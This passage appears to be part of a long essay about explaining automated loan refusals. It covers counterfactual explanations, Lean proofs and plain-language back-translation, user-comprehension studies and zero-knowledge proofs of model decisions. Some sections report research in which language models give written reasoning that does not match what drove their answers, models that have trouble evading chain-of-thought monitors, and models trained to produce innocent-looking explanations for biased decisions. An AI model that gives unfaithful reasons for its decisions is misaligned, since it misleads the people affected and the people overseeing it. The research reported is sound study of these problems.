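- **A change in a feature corresponds to an action.** Someone told to raise his income may take a better-paid job. If the model also counts length of employment, which the explanation didn't mention, he may be refused again.
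- **The training data show which changes are comparable.** One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two would give different advice. Neither figure reflects what the change would cost the applicant.
- **Only this decision matters.** Staying in a job to lengthen an employment record may mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere.
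- **The model is stable, moves in one direction and has two outcomes.** A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five. "Length of employment" then doesn't tell the applicant whether hers was too short or too long.

Formal methods help mainly with the last of these. A solver can prove that a longer employment record never counts against an applicant, or find a case where it does. But the proof would apply only to the model it was about, and lenders retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. A legal commitment of that kind would protect her after retraining, which a proof about the old model could not do.

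They also point out that someone has to choose what to leave out, which gives the lender power. If several changes would lead to approval at different interest rates, the lender could recommend the one that leads to its most profitable loan. Counterfactual explanations usually favour easy changes, so they can hide that a refusal depended mainly on something the applicant cannot change, such as her race.

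### Whether these explanations reveal a wrong decision

Two papers from 2026 examine whether the usual explanations help people contest a decision, and both reach pessimistic conclusions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe an applicant who learns from LIME that requesting a larger loan would have improved her chances. She reasonably concludes that something is wrong with the model. But the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, and the decision to refuse her may still have been right.

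They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- Other models, just as well supported by the data, disagree about her.
- The lender had a wrong value for one of her features, and the correct value would have led to a different decision.
- The lender ignored further information about her that would have overruled the prediction.

A proof that the lender's model must output a refusal for her file does not answer any of these, because it takes the model and the file as given. If a value in the file is wrong, the lender can rerun the model on the corrected file. A proof becomes useful when the correct value is uncertain. If her income is known only to be between $3,000 and $3,500 a month, for instance, a solver could show whether the refusal stands for every figure in that range.

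Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. In the wrong-utilisation example, a lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved with fewer late payments and inquiries, and she would never look at her utilisation. Huang and Grote propose letting people choose and test a limited number of changes. She could then enter her correct utilisation and see the decision change. The limit matters because, as Barocas and colleagues warned, unrestricted testing could eventually reveal the whole model, which lenders would resist. A lender could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer to show that it came from the same model that refused her.

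### Looking inside the model

Feature attributions relate a model's inputs to its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes between the two, which could in principle supply intermediate steps like those in a rule engine's log. Most of this research concerns language models, which some organisations now use to screen applications.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a more readable approximation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace which internal features led to individual answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good causal evidence about a single answer, but the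 method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these accounts left out part of the computation.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applied a simpler technique to hiring. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, several leading models invited Black and female candidates to interview more often than equally qualified white and male ones, with differences of up to 12%. In models whose internals they could access, the researchers found directions in the network's activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralising these kept the differences below 2.5%. The same intervention could test a single decision. If neutralising the direction for race turns a rejection into an invitation, that is strong evidence that race, or something closely associated with it, affected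 the result.

For a small enough network, a verifier might prove that a particular internal component could not have changed the decision, but it could not prove that the component represents race. People assign that label after looking at examples, and a wrong label would do the same harm as a wrong formalisation.

### Shorter proofs and better understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) connects the two fields more directly. The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on every possible input always yields such a bound, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 that takes nearly 17 million runs, and a reader learns nothing from the proof about how the model works.

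A shorter proof has to use the model's mechanism. These models attended most to the largest number and copied it to the output, so a proof could establish those two facts and skip most of the individual cases. Across 102 proof strategies and 151 trained models, shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

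For example, to prove that everyone with 5 points for utilisation and 4 for length of history fails our scorecard, we could check all 451 combinations of points for payments and inquiries. Or we could note that the total is the sum of the points, so it can't exceed 59. The second proof is shorter because it uses a fact about how the scorecard works, and someone who reads it learns why the applicant would have failed with any payment record.

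In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to test competing explanations of how small networks learn a kind of abstract multiplication. Proofs based on their new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in roughly a third of the time needed to check every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful bound on accuracy. Compact proofs can therefore reveal when a plausible explanation leaves out too much.

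This approach has two limits for someone who has been refused. The networks in both papers were tiny, and Gross and colleagues found that small irregularities in a network's weights weaken the bound, because a proof has to allow for the worst case of all of them together, even though each is harmless alone. The proofs also concern overall accuracy across all inputs, so a model proved to be 95% accurate can still be wrong about that person.

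### Reasons written by a language model

An organisation that uses a language model can have it write out its reasoning. The result is fluent and easy to understand, but it may not describe what led to the decision.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, slipping hints into the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

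Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages may no longer apply. There is also some evidence in favour of written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) found that models have difficulty hiding their reasons when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. But rejecting a job applicant is not hard enough to require written steps, and in the hiring experiments the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias revealed by the differences in interview rates.

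Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's account of its reasoning directly with its internals. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the approximate total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That method gives the right answer, but the model had not used it.

A proof that checks a language model's written reasoning cannot show that this reasoning produced the decision. If the model refuses our original applicant and writes that her debt-to-income ratio exceeds 43%, the proof through R1 would be valid. But the model might have based the refusal on her address, like the underwriter who disliked her neighbourhood.

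The lender could avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract her income and debts from her payslips and bank statements. A rule engine could then make the decision from those figures. The engine's log would be faithful to the decision by construction, and a proof could confirm that the rules required that decision. The model could still misread a repaid loan as an outstanding one, but she could find that mistake in the figures the engine used.

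## Putting a proof into plain words, and whether people understand it

Most applicants cannot read the log or the proof behind a lender's refusal, even when the log is faithful and the proof is valid, so somebody has to put one of them into ordinary language. The Lean-Agent Protocol, the gateway for financial software that Rashie and Veda Rashi published in 2026, includes one proposal for automating this step.

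### The Lean-Agent Protocol and its error traces

Compliance officers write a financial firm's policy in English, such as a rule that no trade may exceed 10% of the capital available that day. Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI from the company Harmonic, translates the policy into Lean and repairs its translation until it compiles. When an AI agent later tries to trade 50,000 Apple shares, a gateway intercepts the request and turns it into a formal claim that the trade complies with the policy. If Lean's kernel cannot verify the claim, the gateway blocks the trade and writes a formal error trace to the audit log.

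Rashie claims that this design directly satisfies the CFPB's explainability requirements. But the same paper concedes that showing a consumer the error trace would be "legally insufficient" and would violate the requirement for plain language. Suppose our lender used such a gateway and approved a loan only after Lean had proved that neither R1 nor R2 applied. For our applicant, the error message would be roughly:

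```
error: Tactic `decide` proved that the proposition
  applicant.dti ≤ 43
is false
```

This is no easier to read than the engine's log. It also leaves out her own figure of 47, so whoever explains the refusal has to find that number elsewhere in the program.

The proposed remedy is back-translation, which turns a formal proof or error trace into ordinary language. The gateway would isolate the condition that failed, such as `Debt_to_Income < 0.43` in the paper's example. A language model trained for the task would then look up related material and write the adverse action notice. Rashie calls the result a "direct, one-to-one translation" of the constraint that forced the refusal.

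The paper asserts this without testing it. It links to code and a demonstration but reports no experiments of its own, and its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's work on Cedar. It names two projects as models for back-translation. Herald does pair Lean code with prose, but NL2Lean translates in the opposite direction, from natural language into Lean. The paper's plan for a bank has three phases, and back-translation enters only in the second. The first phase would compare Lean's verdicts with those of human reviewers, which would reveal some errors in formalising the policy, but no phase includes a check of the notices.

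Even the paper's example could mislead an applicant when put into plain words. "Our limit is 43%" is a natural translation of both R1 and the paper's condition, `Debt_to_Income < 0.43`. But an applicant who lowered her ratio to exactly 43% because of a letter saying this would pass under R1 and fail under the paper's condition. The protocol also labels everything it cannot prove "Refuted", so a model might turn a missing card figure into a statement that the applicant's card utilisation was too high.

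### Why the guarantee stops before the sentence

Lean's kernel checks the formal proof, but not the sentence a model writes from it. The compiler rejects a lot of nonsense in translations into Lean, but no comparable check exists for translations from Lean into ordinary language. Ranta (2026) explains in *Symbolic Informalization* that ordinary language has no formal definition, so no program can compare a text with its formal version. A language model can do the translation, but it can also invent things.

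*AIProver* (2026), which presents a system for formalising advanced mathematics, argues that translating out of a formal language is much easier than translating into it. A formal statement lists every assumption, so the writer only has to put them into words, whereas someone formalising a text has to guess what its author left unsaid. On this account, the remaining errors are mostly omissions and small shifts of meaning, which a second reader can catch by comparing the formal and plain versions.

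However, an omission in a credit notice can seriously harm an applicant. Suppose the lender refuses someone under R2 and the model writes only that her credit history is under 24 months. This is true, but it omits her card utilisation, the factor she could have changed soonest. The notice would break Regulation B even though the formal proof contained both factors.

### Templates tied to rules

For a small policy, the safest method is also the oldest. The lender writes a sentence for each rule and the engine fills in the figures:

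> Our records show that your debt payments take [ratio]% of your monthly income. We refuse applications above [limit]%.

The engine should take the limit from R1 itself, so that the sentence stays correct if the lender lowers the limit to 40%. The sentence could still become wrong if somebody changes what R1 tests, which was Swartout's worry about prepared text. An employee should therefore reread the sentence whenever the rule changes, which takes a few minutes with two rules.

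Separate templates become unmanageable when the formal text can combine ideas in unlimited ways, as mathematics does. Ranta is developing a system, Informath, that uses a grammar instead. It converts a statement from Lean or another proof assistant into a very simple common language, then into sentences. It produces matching English, French, German and Swedish versions of one formal statement about odd and even numbers. A lender whose customers speak several languages could use the same method without trusting a language model with each translation.

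The techniques behind Informath are also reversible. Because the grammar permits only sentences with a known formal meaning, a program can parse such a sentence and recover that meaning, which is close to the automatic comparison that ordinary prose doesn't allow. Ranta accepts that making the output fluent is still a research problem, but a credit notice doesn't need much fluency as long as it is clear.

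### Paraphrase by a language model

The most detailed recent measurements of how often a language model mistranslates Lean come from Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*. They had GPT-4.1-mini put 1,242 steps from 38 formal proofs into words. The proofs covered theorems from a Japanese calculus textbook and the smaller results needed for them. In one version, the model had to fill the gaps in a template for each kind of proof step, and it received a library of plain-language descriptions of the definitions and theorems involved. In another version, it had neither. One of the researchers graded every step:

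| Grade | Templates and library | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.1% | 53.2% |
| Wrong information | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Missing information | 1.5% | 18.4% |
| Unnecessary information | 3.9% | 24.5% |
| Formal code left in the text | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Templates greatly reduced omissions and padding. They also slightly increased the share of wrong statements, apparently because they forced the model to name specific variables and theorems it would otherwise have skipped. Leaving out such details makes errors less likely but also makes the explanation less useful to the reader.

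Combining the steps into a readable summary caused further errors. When the model summarised all the steps of a proof at once, 4 of 17 summaries contained invented reasoning or serious logical inconsistencies. In one case, the proof had to show that a number was neither above nor below zero, but the summary left out one of these two parts and still included the conclusion. When the model instead summarised each part separately and then combined the summaries, Hattrori and colleagues found no serious departures from the originals.

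GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, and current models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes. A lender's material is also much simpler than a calculus textbook. But if a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and the model gets one notice in a thousand wrong, 100 people a year receive a wrong reason, in letters that look as trustworthy as the correct ones.

### Formalising the paraphrase again

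A lender can test a paraphrase by translating it back into Lean. One model writes the paraphrase, a second model that has not seen the formal version translates it into Lean, and the lender compares the result with the rule the engine applied.

Comparing the versions is difficult. Researchers who build systems to translate text into Lean often use only language models for the comparison. One model turns the Lean statement back into prose, and another judges whether this prose means the same as the original text. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) reproduced such a pipeline. The translations' accuracy was 97% according to the pipeline, but 67% when the researchers checked them by hand. The model that wrote the prose may have recognised familiar theorems and stated them correctly even when the Lean version was wrong.

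*AIProver* uses a stricter test of whether a Lean theorem means the same thing as a text. Two models from different companies each compare the theorem with the text and with an expert's version in another formal language, if one exists. *AIProver* rejects the theorem if either model finds a mismatch.

Lean can also do the comparison, by trying to prove each formal statement from the other. *AIProver* applied both tests to about 16,600 machine translations that compiled. A language model accepted 83% of them as faithful, and Lean's test accepted about 75%. The two tests disagreed on 4,033 translations, 2,638 of which only the model accepted. Some of those 2,638 may still be faithful, because Lean tries only a fixed list of tactics for a limited time and can miss a proof that exists. For conditions as simple as R1 and R2, Lean could prove or disprove that the two statements are equivalent.

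There is a trap in this test, which *AIProver* illustrates with the statements "n + 0 = n for every n" and "3 + 0 = 3". They differ in meaning, but Lean can prove both without help, so each trivially follows from the other and the test treats them as equivalent. The same thing happens with our applicant:

```lean
example : applicant.dti > 43 ↔
    applicant.history < 24 ∧ applicant.utilisation > 80 := by decide
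```

Lean accepts this because both sides are true of her. A lender that checked its notices this way would approve a letter that cites R2 for a refusal under R1. The lender has to compare the two conditions for every possible applicant instead. Someone with a ratio of 0.50 and a long credit history meets the first condition but not the second, so Lean can prove that the conditions differ.

The second translation can also raise a false alarm. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalises students' written proofs to check them. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs it processed fully correct, but the system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. A lender can tolerate false alarms, because an employee can read the letters that fail the check. False alarms should also become rarer, since Zhang and colleagues found on closer review that few of the newest models'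 translations were wrong.

A more serious limitation is that readers infer more from a letter than it states. Suppose the model adds, "You are welcome to apply again once your debt payments are no more than 43% of your income." The second model would find R1's limit in this sentence, and Lean would confirm that it matches. But most applicants would read the sentence as a promise of approval, which R2 makes false.

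### Three notices for one refusal

The engine refused our applicant under R1. With a template, the reason in her notice would read:

> Our records show that your debt payments take 47% of your monthly income. We refuse applications above 43%.

A language model working from the same file might write something just as good. It might also write this:

> We reviewed your finances and found that your debts are high for your income. We were also concerned about your limited credit history and heavy use of your credit cards.

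This letter sounds kinder, but it omits both figures and adds two reasons that the engine never tested. All three descriptions fit the applicant, so she would have no cause to doubt them. Shanklin and colleagues warn that a creditor could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason instead. A model that adds plausible reasons to its letters makes such a substitution harder to notice, even if nobody at the lender intended one.

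If the lender has the paraphrase formalised again, the second model would turn this letter into three conditions: a high ratio, a short history and high utilisation. R1 has only one, so the comparison fails and the first model tries again:

> We could not approve your application because our records show that 47% of your monthly income goes on debt payments. Our limit is 43%.

The lender has used several model calls and a run of Lean to get what the template would have given it immediately. I doubt a lender with a short policy would gain anything from the more elaborate method. But a benefits agency may have hundreds of rules, and writing all the templates by hand is slow. It could have a language model draft them, formalise the drafts again as a check, and have a lawyer read each one before anyone receives it. Any mistake would then be in a draft that somebody reviews rather than in one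 letter among thousands.

### Whether people can follow a proof

All of this assumes that a reader would understand the translated proof. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies that tested this assumption. The proofs were in description logic, a formal language for defining categories and the relations between them, and participants saw them either as text or as a tree diagram with the conclusion at its root.

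In interviews for the first study, 16 university students who knew some logic each saw four proofs on medical topics, in short and long versions of both formats. They rated the short proofs as easier in either format and ranked the long text last. This fits a smaller study of ten experienced users in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022). When those users compared a condensed proof with a detailed one, six found the condensed proof easier and one preferred the detailed one. But even the experts' preferences varied from task to task.

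The third of the four studies is more relevant to a loan applicant, because most of its 173 online participants had never worked with formal logic. To exclude prior knowledge, the researchers wrote the proofs in English sentences with invented words, such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." Some participants had to say which statement could replace a step in the proof, and others had to say which parts of a summary of the proof were wrong. The average score was 2.36 out of 12. Participants preferred trees to text but scored no higher with them. Being able to reveal a proof step by step didn't improve scores either. The fourth study used simpler proofs, with letters instead of invented words, and its 108 new participants averaged 2.30 out of 6.

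If a lender sent an applicant a letter with a proof attached, she would have to judge whether the letter summarized the proof correctly. These scores suggest that few people could spot a wrong summary unaided. But they probably understate how well she would do with R1, because she knows what debt and income are and the proof has three steps. Many participants were also in a hurry, since they were paid the same however carefully they answered.

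Alrabbaa and colleagues leave open whether people understand more from a full proof than from a bare list of the facts and rules it uses. For the refusal under R1, that list is her ratio of 47% and the rule that refuses anyone above 43%. The full proof adds only the step that 47 is more than 43, which seems unlikely to help her understand the refusal better.

A written proof can also become easier to follow if the reader can explore it. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) linked the sentences of mathematical proofs to an underlying formal representation. Readers who used the links averaged 2.59 out of 3 on comprehension questions, higher than readers who did not, and more of their answers referred to particular steps. Similar links in an online credit notice could let an applicant click on "47%" and see the list of debts behind it, without reading any Lean.

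### Explanations that persuade

Some studies measure whether an explanation makes people accept a decision rather than whether they understand it. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed 20 practising auditors the output of a simulated expert system, with traces, justifications and explanations of its strategy. The justifications persuaded the auditors more than the traces did.

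Persuasive justifications can harm an applicant as well as help her. If the lender refused her because of a wrong figure, the explanation most likely to make her accept the refusal is also the one most likely to stop her from complaining. The auditors, by contrast, were professionals who could judge the system's arguments, and they had nothing at stake in the outcome.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, separated understanding from persuasion in two experiments, each with 45 people in the Netherlands. The participants imagined that they had diabetes and received advice from a computer on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules, for instance that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group saw similar past situations in which the advice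 had been right. A third group saw no explanation.

In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations, then had to predict the system's advice in 30 new ones and name the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor but not significantly better at predicting the advice. They still felt that they understood the system better than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system had no measurable relation to how well they performed.

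A refused applicant needs both abilities, because she has to know which factor counted against her and predict what the lender will do if she changes it. The experiment suggests that a notice stating a rule can help her identify the factor without helping her much to predict the lender's decision. Several participants said they wanted to know why the rules existed, much as Clancey's medical students had needed the reason behind the tetracycline rule.

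In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it treated a day as hot only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Participants learned during the first 18 situations that the advice could be mistaken, but those who saw either kind of explanation still followed it more often than those who saw none, including when it was wrong. They did not make more correct decisions overall. The explanations accurately described the system's thresholds, including the wrong ones, and this made wrong advice more persuasive. A trace of a Robodebt calculation might have had the same effect.

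Telling people that a computer verified the proof could well strengthen this effect, though neither experiment tested this. A lender that does so should at least say what the computer checked. It could write, "A computer checked that our rules lead to this result. It did not check whether the figures in your file are correct." This would be accurate and would let the reader know to check those figures.

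The number of factors in an explanation also seems to matter. Van der Waa and colleagues cite earlier research in medicine in which people relied too much on the system when an explanation listed many factors, and too much on themselves when it listed few. This suggests another reason to keep the list in a notice short, since a long one may convince the applicant without informing her.

### Readers of credit explanations

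Studies that use loans come closer to an applicant's situation, but many of them put participants in the lender's role. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judged loan applications with an AI's help and then commented on its explanations. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that these explanations were hard to understand and gave no reasoning for the rules. Six participants described counterfactual explanations as helpful, but these generally lowered participants' understanding of what was on the screen.

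That last finding casts some doubt on the CJEU's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a statement of what would have changed the result may be enough. It does not refute the suggestion, because "she would have been approved with a lower ratio" is less useful to someone comparing several strangers' applications than to the applicant herself. Experts who discussed credit explanations in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, also disagreed about whether contrastive explanations were easier to understand. They agreed that the company should explain what a contrastive explanation is and how it chose the examples. One expert saw it as a benefit that "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly", which is possible only if the explanation includes the consumer's figures.

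An older experiment put people in the position of a refused customer. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) showed them a bank's screen telling "John" that a neural network had rejected his application. The screen named factors that had fallen outside the acceptable range, such as the average age of his accounts. According to *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), 103 people took part, and some could also click on words for further explanation drawn from more than 50 web pages. Everyone then took a quiz, which began by asking what the system had decided. A common wrong answer was the system's name. People who had only the basic screen could search the web, and many did, with good results. Real applicants can do that too if the notice uses terms they can look up, such as "debt-to-income ratio" rather than "R1".

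Explanations can also leave people less sure that they understand. *Information That Matters* (2024) let 24 people ask questions about an algorithmic decision system and gave them answers. Before the answers, only 4 rated their understanding as poor. Afterwards, several rated it lower than they had before. They may have understood less, or they may have realised how much they had been missing, and the ratings don't show which. Given the insulin experiments, researchers would do better to give people a task than to ask whether an explanation was clear.

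No published study appears to have given people a formal proof of their own refusal and tested how they understood it. The claim that such a proof helps the person affected therefore rests on studies of students, paid volunteers and auditors, most of whom had no loan at stake. Researchers could test the claim directly, without much difficulty, by sending refused applicants one of three letters. The first would state only the deciding factor, the second would add the applicant's own figure and the limit, and the third would also attach a proof. Some of the files would contain an error, such as a loan that the applicant had repaid. Researchers could then count how many people in each group found the error, and how many of those with a proof stopped looking because a computer had verified the decision.

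## Proofs addressed to regulators and courts

Regulators, courts and auditors may have a use for a proof even if applicants can't follow it. They can hire experts to check it, and their questions often differ from the applicant's. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, while an auditor may want to know whether it applied the same rules to everyone.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that auditors can answer their question better with cryptographic proofs than with openness. They reject the proposal that organisations simply publish the source code of their decision programs. Most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. Publication could also show tax cheats what triggers an audit, or expose a lender's trade secrets. Someone who has read the published rule still can't tell whether the organisation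 used it in her case.

Part of their argument also applies to individual explanations. People who check only their own decisions can't detect favouritism towards others, or discrimination that appears only across many cases. Our applicant could receive a perfect explanation of her refusal under R1 and never learn that the lender had waived R1 for a director's nephew.

### Committing to a program and proving what it does

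Kroll and colleagues want organisations to demonstrate procedural regularity, which means deciding every case under rules they fixed in advance and apply consistently. They derive this standard from the constitutional principle of due process. For our lender, their method would work like this:

1. Before taking applications, the lender computes a commitment to its decision program and publishes it, perhaps in a newspaper, to establish the date. The commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the program from it, and the lender can't swap in another program later.
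2. The engine runs on the applicant's file and refuses her. The lender commits to her data and to the result in the same way.
3. The lender produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program turns the committed data into the committed result.
4. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the program or her data.
5. If she sues, the court can order the lender to reveal the program and the data, and can compare both with the commitments.

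Write P for the program, x for her data and y for the result. A, B and C are the three commitments, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the keys that open them. The lender proves that it knows values for which:

> A = commit(P, k₁), B = commit(x, k₂), C = commit(y, k₃), and P(x) = y

With a commitment alone, a lender could commit to gibberish instead of its real rule. A court that opened the commitment years later could punish the lender but would never see the real rule. The zero-knowledge proof prevents this by showing that the committed rule produces the refusal when applied to the applicant's data, which gibberish could not do.

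Random choices need extra care, because an agency that selects people by lottery could rerun its program until it got the names it wanted. Kroll and colleagues propose computing every random number from one starting value, to which several parties contribute, including the person affected. They apply their method to the US diversity visa lottery. As a warning, they cite an employee of a US lottery association who installed software on the drawing system and used its output to buy winning tickets.

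### What the applicant learns from it

Our applicant learns from the proof that the lender committed to its program before she applied, and that this program refuses someone with her data. If her neighbour's proof refers to the same commitment A, she also knows that the lender used the same program for both of them.

She does not learn why the lender refused her. The proof reveals neither R1 nor its limit, so it would fail as a notice under US law and as an explanation under the GDPR. The lender could give her the keys to B and C, and she would then see the 47% and might remember the loan she had repaid, but the rule would still be hidden from her.

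The proof doesn't even establish that the program made the decision. The underwriter who disliked her neighbourhood could defend his refusal with the same proof, because the program would have refused her too. A check against the program would reveal this only if he refused someone whom the program would approve.

The biggest limit, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. Their method can prove somewhat more than regularity. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different. She would then know that her gender didn't count against her, but she still wouldn't know what did.

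### Proving that an explanation came from a hidden model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from the decision to the explanation. A lender with a secret learned model could take its explanations from a second, less objectionable model, or adjust the explanation method until it produced a harmless reason. With ExpProof, the lender commits to the model's weights (the numbers set in training). Each decision then comes with an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that a known method, run on the committed model, produced that explanation.

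The method, LIME, drew 300 random variations on the applicant's file in these tests, ran the model on each, fitted a simple linear model to the outputs and reported the five features with the largest weights. A lender could otherwise redraw the variations until it liked the result, so ExpProof determines them from two random numbers, one that the lender committed to earlier and one that the applicant supplies. To save computation, the proof doesn't repeat the fitting and only checks that the fitted model is close enough to the best possible one.

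LIME reveals little about the model's decision if an applicant is so far from approval that the model rejects every variation on her file. A version called BorderLIME therefore looks for the nearest file that the model would approve, and explains the model's behaviour near that file.

So far, ExpProof works only on very small models. Yadav and colleagues tested it on neural networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six decision trees, using three public datasets with 14 to 23 features. They acknowledge that a company could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, and that the proof would still pass verification.

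Blattner and Spiess's tests on complex credit models showed that LIME can also run correctly and still produce a poor explanation. A proof would certify the run without improving the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example with counterfactuals. An applicant assumes that the bank's advice will still be valid when she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not be. She would not learn this from a proof that the bank computed the advice correctly.

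Yadav and colleagues mention the law only as motivation, citing Wikipedia on the right to explanation. They don't test their explanations against any legal standard.

### Later systems and what the proofs cost

*ZKBoost* (2026) describes a proof that a hidden boosted-tree model came from a specified training procedure and a committed dataset. With such a proof, the lender couldn't add a hidden step that trains the model to produce innocent-looking explanations. The lender could still choose slanted data, because the proof reveals nothing about the dataset.

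*Confidential Guardian* (2025) is meant for an auditor. A company could make its model seem unsure about people it would rather not serve, as an excuse to refuse them. The protocol runs the hidden model on reference data and alerts the auditor if the model's confidence differs too much from its accuracy. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values for training examples rather than for an applicant's features, so it can't supply a reason for a refusal.

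Most research in this field proves only that a model produced a given output. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects proving times for such systems, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) adds a measurement for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Different teams measured these times, so the comparison is rough:

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
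|---|---|---|---|
| A LIME explanation | Two layers of 16 units | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds |
| A BorderLIME explanation | Two layers of 16 units | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds |
| One output | Image network, 15 million parameters | 1.5 minutes | Not given |
| One output | Language model, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| One output | Language model, 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | Not given |

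Proving a LIME explanation takes much more computation than proving a single output because LIME runs the model 300 times. At 6.5 minutes per run, proving all 300 one after another would take over 32 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. Extra hardware may not help much, since *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one existing system stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster protocol, which commits to a whole run in under 6 milliseconds. It drops the usual cryptographic assumptions, and its proofs include some of the model's weights, which a lender that keeps its model secret may not accept. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of their models' outputs, and judged the cost far from commercially viable for the largest models.

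A lender that uses R1 and R2 need not worry about any of this. Its program makes at most three comparisons, so the proof should require little computation.

### A check that an examiner can run again

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format for records that an auditor can recheck later. An AI agent attaches to each of its claims a record containing the claim, its source and the method of checking it. A function called `verify` repeats the check and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

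For our applicant's refusal, the lender would attach a record to each part of its reason:

- a measurement, that her ratio is 0.47, which `verify` compares with the lender's stored data
- an inference, that R1 applies to 0.47, which `verify` repeats
- a citation of the written policy, which `verify` looks up, using a digital fingerprint to detect later changes

An examiner who reran these checks would find some errors that may not show in a letter, such as a limit that differs from the written policy. But the checks would also pass if the lender attached an inference through R2, which the engine never tested. To prevent this, the engine itself would have to create the record when it refuses her. The measurement would also pass if the stored data still included the repaid loan, because Kadaboina assumes that the sources are honest.

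The evidence for Pramāṇa so far concerns the software. An exhaustive search of 38,563 possible states found no violation of the format's own rules, such as the rule that the agent must verify a claim before showing it to anyone. The program passes 84 tests, and a worked example about insurance runs on mock data. An experiment with 100 programming problems examined how well language models review code, but Kadaboina accepts that it does not validate Pramāṇa. Pramāṇa has not yet been tried in a regulated field.

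The paper's legal claims go further than this evidence. It states that regulators in several jurisdictions require records that an outside auditor can re-execute, and cites the CFPB's 2023 circular as an example. The CFPB had withdrawn that circular a year before the paper appeared, and Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be accurate and specific but does not require that an auditor be able to re-execute them. Kadaboina is more careful elsewhere, writing that the records do not by themselves establish compliance. If a language model made the inference, an auditor who reruns it may get a different answer, and he calls it an open legal question whether such a record would be good enough.

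### Trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case

When CK asked why an automated credit assessment had led to her being refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the credit agency cited trade secrecy. The agency had support in Austrian law, which generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets.

The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and may let the person see all or part of the material, but secrecy cannot justify telling her nothing.

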